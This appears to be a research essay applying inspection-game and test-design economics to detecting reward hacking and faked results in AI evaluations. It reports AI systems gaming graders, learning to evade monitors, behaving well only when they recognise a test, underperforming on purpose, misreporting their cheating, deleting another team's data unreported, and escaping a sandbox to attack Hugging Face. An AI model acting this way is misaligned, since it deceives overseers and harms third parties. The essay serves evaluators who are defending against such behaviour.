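Without the promise, the evaluator would lose 83. In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) call this kind of promise leadership, because the inspector announces a strategy and commits to it before the other side chooses. With the promise, a larger penalty also helps the evaluator. If the agent loses 80 from an exposed fake, the evaluator loses only about 9 per report.

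The promise to audit is hard to keep once it has stopped the fakes, because every audit then costs 50 and finds nothing. An evaluator with a tight budget will be tempted to skip a few. To make skipping difficult, the evaluator can pay an outside auditor in advance, or let software draw the reports and start the audits automatically. It could also publish a hash of the random seed before the reports arrive and reveal the seed afterwards, so that anyone can check that it audited the reports it drew.

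Training responds to how often faking actually leads to a low score, whether or not the model has any information about the promise to audit. Software that audits a fixed share of attempts therefore has the same effect as a credible promise. But a developer who audits less often after finding few fakes for a month can expect the fakes to return.

Bounties are an alternative to a promise. In *Verification and the Risk of a Wrong Cascade*, Cheredina and Lukyanov (2025) describe firms that all use the same design of machine and can test it for a fault. A firm that has already decided to replace its machine has no use for the result, but may still run the test if offered a bounty for proof of a fault. If a sponsor paid the evaluator a bounty *V* for each exposed fake, the equilibrium share of fakes would fall to *c*/(*d*(*D* + *V*)). A bounty of 1,000 would halve the share to 4.2%. No bounty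 could bring it to zero, because without fakes the evaluator would have no bounties to collect.

### An agent that counts the audits

Evaluators can often run only a fixed number of checks, and an agent that can see how many are left may wait until they run out before cheating. Von Stengel extends a classic game by Melvin Dresher in which an inspector has fewer inspections than periods to cover, and the other side watches when they are used.

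Suppose the evaluator can audit one of four reports, and an audit always detects a fake. The agent fakes at most once, gaining 1 if it succeeds and losing 1 if it is caught. By von Stengel's formulas, the evaluator should audit the first report with probability 1/5. If it still hasn't used the audit, it should audit the second with probability 1/4, the third with probability 1/3, and the fourth with certainty. Even against this strategy, the agent gains 0.6 on average, because once it has seen the audit, it can safely fake the next report.

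If the evaluator instead picks one of the four reports at random and keeps the choice secret until the end, a fake has a 1/4 chance of exposure and the average gain falls to 0.5. That gain is still positive, so one audit in four is too few to deter the agent.

A commitment doesn't solve this problem if the agent can see the budget. In von Stengel's version with a committed inspector, the other side obeys the rules only while inspections remain. An evaluator should therefore use a separate random draw to decide each audit, keep the audit rate constant, and reserve enough money to pay for more audits than expected. This matters most for agents that keep notes between tasks, because they could record which reports led to an audit.

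### What a model loses when an audit exposes a fake

If the agent loses nothing when a fake is exposed, an imperfect audit can't deter it. With a detection rate of 60%, an agent whose every report is audited still gets away with 40% of its fakes and gains 4 on average. The formula for the audit rate gives 1/*d*, or 167%, which is impossible. The audits still help the evaluator by catching most of the fakes, but they give the agent no reason to stop trying.

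In an ordinary test, a model loses almost nothing if its fake is exposed. In training, the penalty is the difference between the score for an exposed fake and the score an honest attempt would have earned, and its size depends on the task.

Suppose a pass scores 1 and both an honest failure and an exposed fake score 0, which is similar to the rule in the Beam report, where exposed hacks earned no reward. Suppose also that every faked attempt would pass if no audit exposed it:

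- On an easy task that the model passes honestly 95% of the time, honest work scores 0.95 on average. If the developer audits every attempt, faking scores 0.40, so training favours honesty.
- On a hard task that the model passes honestly 5% of the time, honest work scores 0.05. Faking still scores 0.40, so training favours faking.

To discourage faking on the hard task, the developer has to score a detected fake below an honest failure. If the developer audits every attempt, that score has to be lower than −0.58. If the developer audits only a third, 80% of fakes go undetected and the score has to be lower than −3.75.

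Penalties of that size are dangerous if auditors sometimes condemn honest reports. In the earlier example, if auditors wrongly condemn 10% of the honest reports they check, and those reports incur the same penalty of 40, honesty becomes less attractive. The evaluator then needs to audit 38% of reports instead of 33% to deter fakes, and each honest report loses 1.5 on average. In training, such mistakes would also teach the model to avoid honest methods that looked suspicious to the auditor.

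Penalties are easier to arrange when the party reporting the improvement is a company. A developer cares about losing a contract or having to delay a release after an audit, and it can respond by changing how it trains the next model.

### How often a monitor finds the hack

The 60% detection rate was an assumption. HackBench, from Li and colleagues, gives some evidence about the real rate. It tests whether language models, called monitors, can list the exact commands that carried out a hack.

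All 169 trajectories contain at least one hack, but the hacks are hard to find. The median trajectory is about 1.06 million characters long and has 264 commands, one of which is a hack. Of eight monitors, Claude Opus 5 had the highest average F1 score, 64.88 out of 100, and GLM-5.2 had the lowest, 32.33.

An F1 score combines precision, the share of flagged commands that really were hacks, with recall, the share of hacking commands that the monitor flagged:

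$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Claude Opus 5 had an average precision of 69.68% and an average recall of 72.64%. (Putting these averages into the formula gives 71, not 64.88, because Li and colleagues calculated F1 for each trajectory before averaging.)

The detection rate *d* in the inspection game is the chance that an audit exposes a faked report. The F1 score of 0.65 shouldn't be used as *d*, because false alarms lower F1, through precision, but don't affect *d*. Recall is closer to *d*, but it counts commands instead of reports. If a run contains ten hacking commands and the monitor flags three, its recall is 30%, but the evaluator has still caught the fake. A monitor that flags only the command just before the hack scores zero for that run, although a person who looked there would probably notice the hack.

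For these reasons, the best monitor's detection rate per report could be higher than 73%. It could also be lower outside HackBench. Li and colleagues found their 41 natural examples by having GPT-5.6 Sol screen trajectories and people check the results, so those examples don't include any hacks that the screening missed. The hacks inserted into the other 128 trajectories may be easier or harder to spot than hacks that agents come up with themselves.

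HackBench also can't show how often a monitor would flag an honest agent, because it contains no honest runs. That rate matters a lot when fakes are rare. Suppose that 8.3% of reports are fakes and that a monitor flags 60% of the fakes and 10% of the honest reports. It would flag about 14% of all reports, and only 35% of those would be fakes. A person would have to look at the flagged commands before anyone imposed a penalty.

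A clean result is limited evidence too. With the same detection rate and no false alarms, a report that passes an audit still has a 3.5% chance of being fake, down from 8.3% before the audit. Cheredina and Lukyanov show how this can mislead people who learn from one another's tests. In one of their examples, the design is faulty, but each test has only a 50% chance of proving it. When firms can test, the chance that they all end up wrongly keeping their machines rises from about 8% to 14%, because they treat a test that found nothing as evidence that the design is sound. The opposite mistake, replacing sound machines, becomes much rarer, and the firms do better overall.

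### What it costs to read a trajectory

Li and colleagues give no prices, but the length of their transcripts allows a rough estimate. At four characters per token, the median transcript is about 266,000 tokens long. If a monitor costs $5 per million tokens, one reading costs about $1.30, plus a little for the monitor's output. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 12 hours, which comes to $1,200 at $100 an hour. Both prices are assumptions, and an experienced reviewer would skim much of the log, but the human review costs several hundred times as much, so the monitor would still be cheaper even if these estimates are well off.

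Suppose accepting a fake report costs the evaluator $1,000. Reading the whole transcript by hand would then never be worthwhile, even if every report were fake and the reader caught them all. An evaluator with no other way to check would accept every report.

Suppose a monitor exposes 70% of fakes and flags one report in seven, and a person spends 15 minutes on each flagged report. Checking then costs about $5 per report on average, and the equilibrium share of fakes falls to 0.7%.

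A rerun can take from about an hour, for METR's NanoGPT checks, to eight days, for Weco's self-improvement run. Monitoring can't replace reruns because it can't show whether a timing was lucky, but it may detect a trick that reruns don't expose.

At $5 a report, many evaluators could afford to check everything. Deterrence then depends on the detection rate and the penalty rather than the audit rate. If a monitor exposes 70% of fakes, the agent has to lose at least 43% as much from an exposed fake as it gains from a successful one to deter faking.

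### Fakes that the monitor tends to miss

An average detection rate can obscure differences between kinds of fake. Suppose there are two kinds, equally common, and an audit exposes 95% of one and 25% of the other. The average is 60%, as in the earlier example. With a gain of 10 and a penalty of 40, auditing slightly over a third of reports would deter both kinds if each were detected at that average rate. At their actual rates, the agent would lose about 6 on average from the easily detected kind and gain about 6 from the other. Deterring the second kind would require auditing 80% of reports.

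Training can therefore push a model towards cheating that its monitor misses. If the developer lowers the score whenever the monitor raises an alarm, the model learns to avoid alarms, whether by working honestly or by cheating undetected. Li and colleagues cite earlier research which found that monitoring a model's written reasoning can catch reward hacking but becomes fragile when developers optimise against the monitor.

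This is a serious objection to using a monitor's verdict as a training signal, but a developer who ignores the verdict rewards the fakes the monitor caught. Which danger is greater depends on how many kinds of fake the monitor misses and how easily the model finds them. HackBench doesn't measure either of these.

A developer can watch for a model learning to avoid its monitor by keeping a second check out of training. For example, people could review a random sample of attempts, including ones the monitor passed, and use the results only to estimate how many hacks the monitor misses. If the monitor's alarms fall from 8% of attempts to 1% while the reviewers still find hacks in 5%, the model has partly learned to avoid the monitor. If 5% of attempts contain a hack, a sample of 60 has a 95% chance of including at least one. Reading all 60 in full would take about 720 hours and cost $72,000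 at the earlier rates, so most developers would settle for partial readings that miss some hacks.

When the monitor raises an alarm, developers can also repair the task so that the shortcut fails in every later attempt, including those the monitor would have missed.

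## Setting pass marks and score weights when scores can be inflated

Fixing a task removes only the shortcuts that someone has found. A developer can often still raise a score by more than the AI has improved, for example by tuning an agent to known features of the test or by reporting only the best of many runs. If this takes effort or money, the score is still useful, but the evaluator has to allow for inflation when setting the pass mark, weighting the score and deciding how often to test.

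### A pass mark above the real standard

Suppose an evaluator wants to accept a new agent only if it really solves at least 20 more tasks in every 100 than the old one. Acceptance is worth 10 units to the developer, who must spend 1 unit for each point of inflation. If the pass mark is 20, a developer whose agent truly gained 12 points can spend 8 units to reach it and come out 2 ahead. Every agent with a true gain above 10 points will therefore pass.

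*Test Design under Falsification* (Perez-Richet and Skreta, 2022) works out the best test for this kind of problem. If faking is costly enough, the evaluator should set the pass mark at the highest score that an agent exactly at the standard can reach without spending more than the reward on faking. For an agent at the standard of 20, inflating the gain to 30 costs the full reward of 10, so the pass mark should be 30.

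| True gain | Cost of reaching 20 | Result with a mark of 20 | Cost of reaching 30 | Result with a mark of 30 |
|---:|---:|---|---:|---|
| 8 | 12 | Fails | 22 | Fails |
| 12 | 8 | Passes | 18 | Fails |
| 19 | 1 | Passes | 11 | Fails |
| 20 | 0 | Passes | 10 | Passes |
| 25 | 0 | Passes | 5 | Passes |
| 30 | 0 | Passes | 0 | Passes |

(At a true gain of exactly 20, the developer is indifferent, and the table assumes that it inflates.)

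With a pass mark of 30, the evaluator accepts every agent that meets the real standard and no others. But agents with true gains between 20 and 30 pass only because their developers inflate the result. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, and they prove that the best test in their model always involves some of it. The pass mark also has to rise with the reward for acceptance, so if acceptance becomes worth 15, the mark should move to 35.

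This rule hurts honest developers, because an agent with a real gain of 25 fails unless its score is inflated. The evaluator could instead accept a reported gain of 25 half the time. That chance is worth 5 to the developer, the same as it would have left after spending 5 to inflate the score to 30, so it loses nothing by reporting honestly. But the evaluator would then reject half of the honest agents at that level. A raised pass mark would work even worse as a training reward, since it would teach capable models to inflate their scores. It is better suited to judging developers' claims.

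Raising the mark also makes sense only if developers respond by faking. In *Multi-dimensional Test Design*, Qiu and Shan (2025) find that the best test is stricter than the true criteria when agents misrepresent their qualities, but is set exactly at those criteria when agents really change their qualities. If the developer with a gain of 12 can add 8 real points at a cost of 8, the evaluator should want it to do so, and a mark of 30 would discourage it.

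Qiu and Shan recommend giving all the tests at once when the improvement is real. If the tests were given one after another, a bank could buy liquid assets to pass a liquidity test, then sell them before a test of its debts. Similarly, an evaluator who wants a program that is both fast and accurate should measure speed and accuracy on the same version.

### When the scale is too short

If the old agent already solved 72 of 100 tasks, the new one can gain at most 28 points, so the evaluator can't set a pass mark of 30. With a pass mark of 28, a developer whose agent gained 19 points could fake the other 9 and still come out ahead by 1.

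In this situation, Perez-Richet and Skreta's best test gives a reported gain of 19 a 10% chance of acceptance. That chance is worth 1 to the developer, so the developer gains nothing by faking. The evaluator knowingly accepts a few agents below the standard because otherwise all such agents would fake results that guarantee acceptance. If agents already score close to the maximum on a benchmark, the evaluator therefore has little room to correct for inflation.

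If faking is easier still, the evaluator also has to reject some agents with top scores, or very weak agents would find it worthwhile to fake one. When faking takes no effort, the score carries no information, and the evaluator can only accept or reject everyone based on what it knew before the test. Scores remain useful if the evaluator can detect how much a developer inflated them and discount them accordingly. Perez-Richet and Skreta find that detection helps most when faking is easy, which is a good reason to spend the audit budget on the benchmarks that are easiest to game.

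### Giving an inflated score less weight

Many decisions involve more than a pass or fail. A company might divide its computing budget among research agents according to their estimated quality, and would then have to decide how much weight to give a benchmark score in each estimate.

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, assume that agents inflate a score more when it counts for more, and that some are better at it than others. Let *q* be an agent's true quality, *g* its gaming ability and *b* the weight that the evaluator gives the score. In the simplest case, the score is

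$$x = q + bg$$

and the agent's rating is *bx* plus a constant. Suppose that quality and gaming ability are unrelated, that each has a variance of 1, and that the constant corrects for the average inflation. The average squared gap between rating and quality is then

$$E = (1-b)^2 + b^4$$

The first term is the error from the evaluator reacting too weakly to real differences in quality. The second is the error from mistaking differences in gaming ability for differences in quality.

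| How the evaluator chooses the weight | Weight | Error |
|---|---:|---:|
| Ignores the score | 0 | 1 |
| Uses data from before anyone had a reason to inflate | 1 | 1 |
| Re-estimates until the weight stops changing | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Commits in advance to the best weight | 0.59 | 0.29 |

Before the score mattered, it equalled quality, so an evaluator using the old data would give it a weight of 1. Once agents respond to that weight, the rating is no more accurate than one that ignores the score. If the evaluator keeps collecting new data and re-estimating the weight, it settles at 0.68. The best weight is lower, because a small cut from 0.68 makes agents inflate less and otherwise barely affects accuracy.

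The evaluator has to fix the lower weight in advance and keep to it, as with a promise to audit, despite the temptation to raise it later. When agents expect a weight of 0.59, their scores are more informative, and re-estimating the weight from those scores would give 0.74. Switching to 0.74 would cut the error to 0.26 until agents adjusted, and then raise it to 0.37.

The best weight also falls as the stakes rise. If agents inflate their scores twice as much at any given weight, the best weight drops from 0.59 to 0.42. So when a benchmark starts being used to decide contracts or releases, the evaluator should rely on it less, even if it predicted quality well in the past.

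The harm from score inflation depends on how much agents differ in gaming ability. If every developer inflated its score by 5 points, the evaluator could subtract 5 and lose no information. Frankel and Kartik note that the result can reverse if the evaluator values gaming ability itself, as it might when choosing an agent to look for security flaws. A small customer can't improve a popular leaderboard by giving it less weight, because developers won't change their behaviour for one customer.

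*Scoring Strategic Agents* (Ball, 2019) extends the analysis to several scores that a separate organisation combines into one. The best total underweights some scores to discourage gaming and overweights others to stay right on average. The decision-maker may be tempted to undo these adjustments but can't, because they see only the total. This partly solves the problem of temptation.

The benefit of showing the decision-maker only a combined total can be very small. In one of Ball's examples, two scores are equally informative, but gaming ability varies twice as much on the second. Solving the equations gives weights of 0.34 and 0.28 when the decision-maker sees both scores, and 0.35 and 0.27 in the best combined total. The combined total reduces the error only from 0.377 to 0.376. Hiding the separate scores also makes it harder for outsiders to notice a faulty benchmark, so an evaluator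 would need a larger gain to justify hiding them.

Some evidence suggests that allowing for gaming works in practice. Ball cites a field experiment in which Björkegren and colleagues estimated how people manipulated their data and built a decision rule around those estimates. The rule did better than one trained without considering manipulation.

### Rewarding improvement instead of gaming

Frankel and Kartik treat everything an agent does to raise its score as gaming. But a lower weight also reduces the reward for real improvement, which matters if the evaluator is training a model or paying a developer to improve one.

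Kleinberg and Raghavan (2018), in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?*, ask when a scoring rule can encourage people to put effort into improvement. In their example, a teacher grades students on a test and on homework. Suppose an hour of studying raises both marks by 2 points, an hour of cheating on the test raises only the test mark, by 3 points, and an hour of copying homework raises only the homework mark, also by 3.

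The teacher can make studying the best choice even though cheating is the fastest way to raise either mark. An hour of studying raises both marks by 2 points, while an hour of cheating raises only one of them, by 3. If the two marks count equally, studying adds 2 points to the final grade and cheating adds 1.5. If only the test counts, studying still adds 2 but cheating adds 3. Studying is the best choice as long as the test makes up between one third and two thirds of the grade.

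To see whether any weights will work, calculate how much cheating could replace an hour of studying. The student would need two thirds of an hour of cheating on the test and two thirds of an hour of copying homework:

$$\frac{2}{3} + \frac{2}{3} = \frac{4}{3} > 1$$

The replacement takes longer than an hour, so suitable weights exist. If an hour of either kind of cheating added 5 points instead of 3, the replacement would take only 2/5 + 2/5 = 4/5 of an hour, and a student could do better by cheating whatever the weights were.

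A more complex scoring formula wouldn't help, because Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if any rule that rewards higher marks can produce the desired effort, a weighted sum can too. When no weights work, the evaluator has to change the tests. Adding a third test would bring the replacement time to 6/5 of an hour and make studying worthwhile again, if studying also raised its mark by 2 points an hour and cheating on it took a separate method. But if a single trick raised all three marks by more than 2 points an hour each, no weighting would make studying worthwhile.

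For an agent that speeds up GPU kernels, the evaluator could combine the kernel's speed in isolation with the speed of a full training run that uses it. A real speedup can improve both, while a trick that inflates the first measurement usually leaves the second unchanged. Neither measure should dominate the reward, because gaming that measure alone could then become the best strategy.

### How hard an evaluator can usefully test

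*Dynamic Test Design* (Cetemen and Dilmé, 2026) shows that responding to doubtful scores with more testing can backfire, because a more powerful test also gives an unable agent more reason to imitate an able one.

In the model, an evaluator keeps an agent on probation while looking for conclusive evidence of its ability. An able agent always works to a high standard. An unable one can imitate it at a cost of *c* per month, for instance if its developer pays engineers to correct its work. Work at the high standard produces a pass at rate λ_G, and work below it produces a fail at rate λ_B. The evaluator accepts the agent after a pass and rejects it after a fail.

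Let *H* be the value of acceptance to the unable agent's developer, *F* the value of rejection and *V* the value of remaining on probation. Imitation gives a chance of moving from *V* up to *H* and removes the chance of falling from *V* to *F*. The developer has no reason to imitate if these benefits, per month, are no greater than the cost:

$$\lambda_G(H-V) + \lambda_B(V-F) \le c$$

Suppose *H* is 10, *F* is −5 and *V* is 2. A pass is then worth 8 to the developer, and avoiding a fail is worth 7, so the condition becomes 8λ_G + 7λ_B ≤ *c*. The table shows the highest rates that satisfy it.

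| Evidence the evaluator looks for | Highest monthly rate if *c* = 4 | Highest monthly rate if *c* = 8 |
|---|---:|---:|
| Passes only | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Fails only | 0.57 | 1.14 |
| Both, at equal rates | 0.27 each | 0.53 each |

If imitation costs 4 a month and the evaluator looks only for passes, an able agent waits two months on average. If the evaluator doubles the testing rate to shorten the wait, imitation brings in 8 a month and still costs 4. Unable agents then pass as often as able ones, so a pass is no longer evidence of ability. The evaluator can safely double the rate if it first raises the cost of imitation to 8. An evaluator should therefore make faking harder, for example with fresh hidden tasks, before it tests more intensively.

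The value of 2 for *V* is only an illustration. In Cetemen and Dilmé's equilibria, unable agents don't imitate, so they never pass and can only wait for rejection, which makes *V* negative. If *V* is −1 and *c* is 4, the highest rate is 0.36 for passes and 1 for fails. An agent close to rejection has little to lose by failing, so the evaluator can look hard for failures without provoking imitation. Similarly, the evaluator can look hard for passes when the developer already has most of the benefits of acceptance and little more to gain.

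The evaluator mostly looks for one kind of evidence at a time, either passes or failures. Able agents tend to get a decision sooner when it looks for passes, and unable agents when it looks for failures. Once probation begins, the evaluator eventually classifies every agent correctly, but the harm from the delay may outweigh the benefit of the accuracy.

Suppose the evaluator gains 10 by accepting an able agent and loses 10 by accepting an unable one. With the same values of *H* and *F*, probation is worthwhile only if *c* is more than three times the evaluator's own monthly cost of running it. If that cost is 2, *c* must exceed 6. With a *c* of 4, the evaluator should accept or reject the agent immediately, based on what it already knows. With a *c* of 8, probation is worthwhile if the evaluator is sufficiently unsure whether the agent is able.

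### When the cost of faking is unknown

To set the pass mark, the evaluator needs to know how much faking costs, and a wrong estimate can lead to many bad decisions. In the example with a mark of 30, suppose each point of inflation costs 0.5 instead of 1. Developers can then inflate a score by up to 20 points, so every agent whose true gain is at least 10 will pass. If each point costs 2, they can inflate it by only 5, and the evaluator rejects agents with true gains between 20 and 25.

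When the cost of inflating a score varies between developers, no single pass mark works for all of them. If each added point costs some developers 0.5 and others 1, a mark of 30 passes unqualified developers in the first group, and a mark of 40 fails qualified developers in the second. In preliminary work in *Score-based mechanisms*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2024) allow for such hidden differences and find that the best rule may still call for inflated scores.

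How the cost rises matters even more, because a higher pass mark deters faking only if inflating a score further costs more. With reward hacking, it often doesn't. If a trick like o3's kernel hack costs 8 and can produce any score, every developer can profit from it at any pass mark, so the evaluator has to repair the grader.

Faking improvement by reporting the best of many runs takes much more computing as the pass mark rises. Going from 10 runs to 100 increases the average false lead by only about one standard deviation of the measurement error. Raising the pass mark by that much therefore means that faking a pass takes roughly ten times as many runs, which is a strong deterrent if each run uses a lot of computing.

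Cetemen and Dilmé also assume that an agent is either able or unable and stays that way. But a developer can replace its model halfway through a probation, and the earlier results then no longer describe the model being tested. The evaluator should test a frozen version and restart the probation if the developer changes it.

These economists assume that whoever produces the score knows the rule and responds to it. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) relaxes this assumption by considering agents who don't fully understand the rule or how their actions affect their score. But keeping the rule secret is not a dependable defence because, as Kleinberg and Raghavan point out, people can learn about it from the decisions it produces.

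A developer can use a published pass mark to calculate whether inflating a score is worthwhile, but a model's behavior learned in training may not change in response to the mark at all unless the developer builds it into the training reward.

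## Claims of better behaviour and tests the model recognises

A model that doesn't respond to a published pass mark may still respond to signs of a test, such as an unusually tidy task or a file of answers in a conspicuous place. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's recognition that it is being tested. It is a particular problem when a developer claims that its new model cheats less than the old one.

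It is easier to show that a model can do more than to show that it doesn't cheat, because a genuine success sets a lower bound on ability, while a claim about cheating covers every job that users will give the model. Even if test runs were a fair sample of those jobs, 300 runs without cheating would still be compatible with a true cheating rate of 1%. The runs aren't a fair sample if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test.

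OpenAI reports that models' awareness of being evaluated has influenced the results of tests of their behaviour. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states that AI systems typically know when somebody is testing them, and can and do choose to behave better.

### Good behaviour for the length of a test

Hurd's condition for honest signalling fails when a model that cheats in ordinary use recognises a test. The model can work honestly for a few hours and then go back to cheating. It gives up only the points that cheating would have earned, and if the evaluator penalises cheating, it may give up nothing. A well-behaved model gives up nothing either, so the differential trade-off that the condition requires is missing.

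If a developer penalises cheating mostly in training tasks that look like tests, training can produce a model that is honest mostly in such tasks, even if the model doesn't plan this.

Suppose a model cheats in a share *u* of the jobs it takes for real work and never in those it takes for tests. It recognises a share *h* of tests and mistakes a share *f* of real jobs for tests. Its cheating rates are then

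$$\text{in tests} = u(1-h) \qquad \text{in real use} = u(1-f)$$

Let *u* be 40% and *f* be 5% for both an old model and a new one. If the old model recognises 10% of tests, it cheats in 36% of test runs. If the new one recognises 90%, it cheats in 4%. The developer can report that cheating has fallen by almost nine-tenths, although both models cheat in 38% of real jobs.

### One cheat in 125 runs

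In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public comparison of 20 models. Its reward hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%.

*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports a much wider full range. Gemini 3.8 Flash came last at 62.8%, while Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 tied at 4.1%. The scenarios belong to 11 environments, and Gray Swan ran each variant five times. In one example, an agent that had to free space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, then finished without reporting it.

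Each model was run five times on each of 25 scenarios, or 125 times in total, so 0.8% is about one run. A single cheat in 125 runs is consistent with a true rate from almost zero to about 4%, and repeats of one scenario probably resemble each other, which adds to the uncertainty. GPT-6.2 Astra's lead over the two Claude models could therefore be luck, though its lead over Gemini 3.8 Flash could not.

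Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. An outside test is still useful because most public data on model safety comes from the developers' own evaluations (InternetUA, *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*, 2026).

Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data. This prevents a model from memorising them, but a model can still recognise an unfamiliar task as a test. A model that is honest only when it recognises a test would have the same published rate as one that is always honest. This doubt is greatest for the models with the best scores, because a model that cheats in 62.8% of runs plainly isn't hiding its cheating from the evaluator.

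### One added sentence

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), published two days after the release of Claude Fable 5.2, reports a direct test of how much it matters whether a model recognises an evaluation. The experiment used a honeypot, a task with a tempting shortcut planted in it. In half of the comparison, the instructions began with the sentence: "This environment is part of a benchmark that measures agent behaviour." The table shows how often each model took the shortcut.

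| Model | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---:|---:|
| Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
| Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Fable 5.2 cheated 40% less often than Fable 5.1 without the sentence and 87% less often with it. A developer who tested both models on an openly labelled benchmark would report more than twice the improvement seen without the sentence.

This small study of one honeypot took a couple of days, and its author, peralice, calls it "very tentative". The original title described the model as "Very, Very Paranoid", but peralice changed it after a reader's comment and is no longer so sure that the description is true.

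Small studies can detect only large reactions. By the rule of thumb used earlier for comparing two agents, an evaluator needs about 36 runs with the sentence and 36 without it to detect a fall from 34% to 7%. Detecting a fall from 57% to 53% takes about 2,500 runs of each kind. A small experiment therefore can't establish that Fable 5.1 ignored the sentence.

The sentence may also have worked as a warning that somebody cares how the model behaves, which could reduce cheating even in a model that treats tests and real work alike. An evaluator could separate the two effects by adding a third condition, with instructions to behave well but no mention of a test.

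On a wider set of honeypots, Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, compared with about 30% for Opus 5.5, the next best model. At first peralice suspected that the grader had flagged even these runs by mistake, because the model's account of its work looked innocent. Closer inspection showed that the numbers in the model's description of its solutions differed slightly from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did.

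The result was also less reassuring on a task with accidental flaws instead of a planted shortcut, where Fable 5.2 tuned its solution to the test data and moved an unusual amount of work outside the part of the program that the grader measured. The study tentatively concludes that the model lies, overclaims and exploits weak graders about as much as Opus 5.5 does. Gray Swan's equal scores for the two models fit that conclusion better than the honeypot results do. Honeypots may be unusually easy to recognise, in which case a low cheating rate on them is poor evidence about other kinds of cheating.

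### When recognising a test makes behaviour worse

*Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* describes awareness of a test making a model's behaviour worse in a simulated business. Claude Fable 5 called price-fixing "unethical and illegal, even in a simulation", and then pursued it anyway. It often justified misconduct on the grounds that its customers weren't real. A model that cheats for this reason might behave better with real customers. The simulation would then overstate the problem, so an evaluator can't assume that the measured cheating rate is a minimum.

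Recognising a test can also give a model a reason to cheat. Faisal reports that OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test in July 2026 escaped their isolated environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face. About 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages while looking for ways to deceive the automatic scorer. The agents were evidently trying to beat a test, but their attack did real harm to Hugging Face.

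An evaluator who knows only that a model recognised the test therefore can't tell whether to adjust its cheating rate up or down.

### Failing on purpose

A model that recognises a test can also do badly on purpose. It might have learned to do so if high scores on tests of dangerous abilities led its developer to restrict or retrain it. METR warns that capable models may do this, and has improved the automated monitors it uses to look for deliberate underperformance.

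A model that can solve a problem can very easily fake inability by submitting a wrong answer, whereas a model that can't solve it has no simple way to produce the solution. A low score is therefore much weaker evidence of inability than a high score earned without cheating is of ability.

Suppose an evaluator thinks there is an even chance that a model has some ability. A model with the ability passes the test nine times in ten if it tries, and a model without it always fails. If the evaluator is certain that the model tried, a failed test lowers the chance that it has the ability from 50% to 9%. If there is an even chance that an able model would fail on purpose, a failed test lowers it only to 35%. If an able model would certainly fail on purpose, the chance stays at 50%, so the evaluator learns nothing from the failure.

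Deliberate underperformance is detectable when it is clumsy. Someone who guesses on 100 questions with four options each gets about 25 right, and would score 10 or less in fewer than one test in a thousand. A model that scores 10 probably knows many of the answers and is avoiding them. Failing easy problems while solving harder ones of the same kind is also suspicious, as is a score that leaps after training on a handful of examples, too few to have taught the skill. A model that underperforms less obviously would show none of these signs.

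Deliberate underperformance by the old model can also create a false improvement. If the old model could solve 50% of the tasks but deliberately solved only 30%, a new model with the same ability, performing at its full level, will appear 20 percentage points better. The evaluator therefore needs to check the "before" runs for deliberate failure as carefully as the "after" runs for cheating.

### Making the test look like work

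An evaluator can make good behaviour hard to fake again by making tests difficult to distinguish from real jobs. To behave well in every test, a model then has to behave well in many real jobs too, because it can't reliably tell which are tests.

In the earlier example, the new model recognised 90% of tests and mistook only 5% of real jobs for tests, so looking good on tests meant giving up only 5% of its chances to cheat in real jobs. Suppose that more realistic tests changed those shares to 60% and 50%. The model would cheat in 16% of test runs and 20% of real jobs. The test result would be close to the real rate, and the model would have given up half of its chances to cheat in real jobs. If it couldn't tell tests from real jobs at all, the two rates would be equal.

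A model can recognise a test even when it is realistic and drawn from real work. Senior SWE-Bench is a set of programming tasks that allows internet access by design. Its makers at first saw signs of reward hacking in fewer than 1% of runs. Then Claude Fable 5 noticed that one task seemed to match a change in Immich, a public software project, and proposed checking whether it could look up the real solution. Snorkel AI's *Adapting Senior SWE-Bench for more benchmark-aware models* (2026) describes the restrictions the company added in response and concedes that no benchmark is entirely free of such clues.

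METR is considering highly realistic simulations but says it is unclear whether they will be feasible. The simulations would also have to keep improving, because the next model may recognise one that deceived this year's. Evaluators can instead study records of real jobs, as Transluce did with coding sessions, but then they can't choose which temptations the model encounters.

### Changing the cue and keeping the task

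The evaluator can also keep the task the same and vary only the signs that it is a test, as the Fable 5.2 experiment did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) uses the term "evaluation invariance" for behaviour that stays the same in both conditions. Being honest only when the signs are present then counts against a model, because the difference between the conditions reveals it.

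Other evidence also indicates that such cues can change behaviour. *Why do models task game* reports that DeepSeek v4 Pro's beliefs about oversight and the grader's competence causally influence whether it games a task. Based on preliminary experiments with tic-tac-toe and chess, *Principled interpretability of reward hacking* describes GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 3 Pro as deciding whether to cheat through a kind of cost-benefit analysis. If that description is right, a model's behaviour in a test with obvious supervision is weak evidence of how it behaves without supervision.

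To test a claim of better behaviour, an evaluator should run both the old and the new model with and without the cue, and give more weight to the results without it. In the Fable comparison, that means giving more weight to the 40% fall than to the 87% fall.

Even the 40% could be too high. A model may recognise the task as a test without any added sentence, in which case both conditions measure its behaviour in a recognised test. Similar rates in the two conditions can mean that the model behaves the same whether or not it recognises a test, or that it recognised the test in both conditions.

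### Signals inside the model

Asking the model what it knew doesn't reliably distinguish these cases. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, asked models whether they had done anything prohibited or suspicious, the models didn't consistently acknowledge their attempts to cheat. They described the cheating as wrong less than half the time. In some cases they may really have misunderstood the rules.

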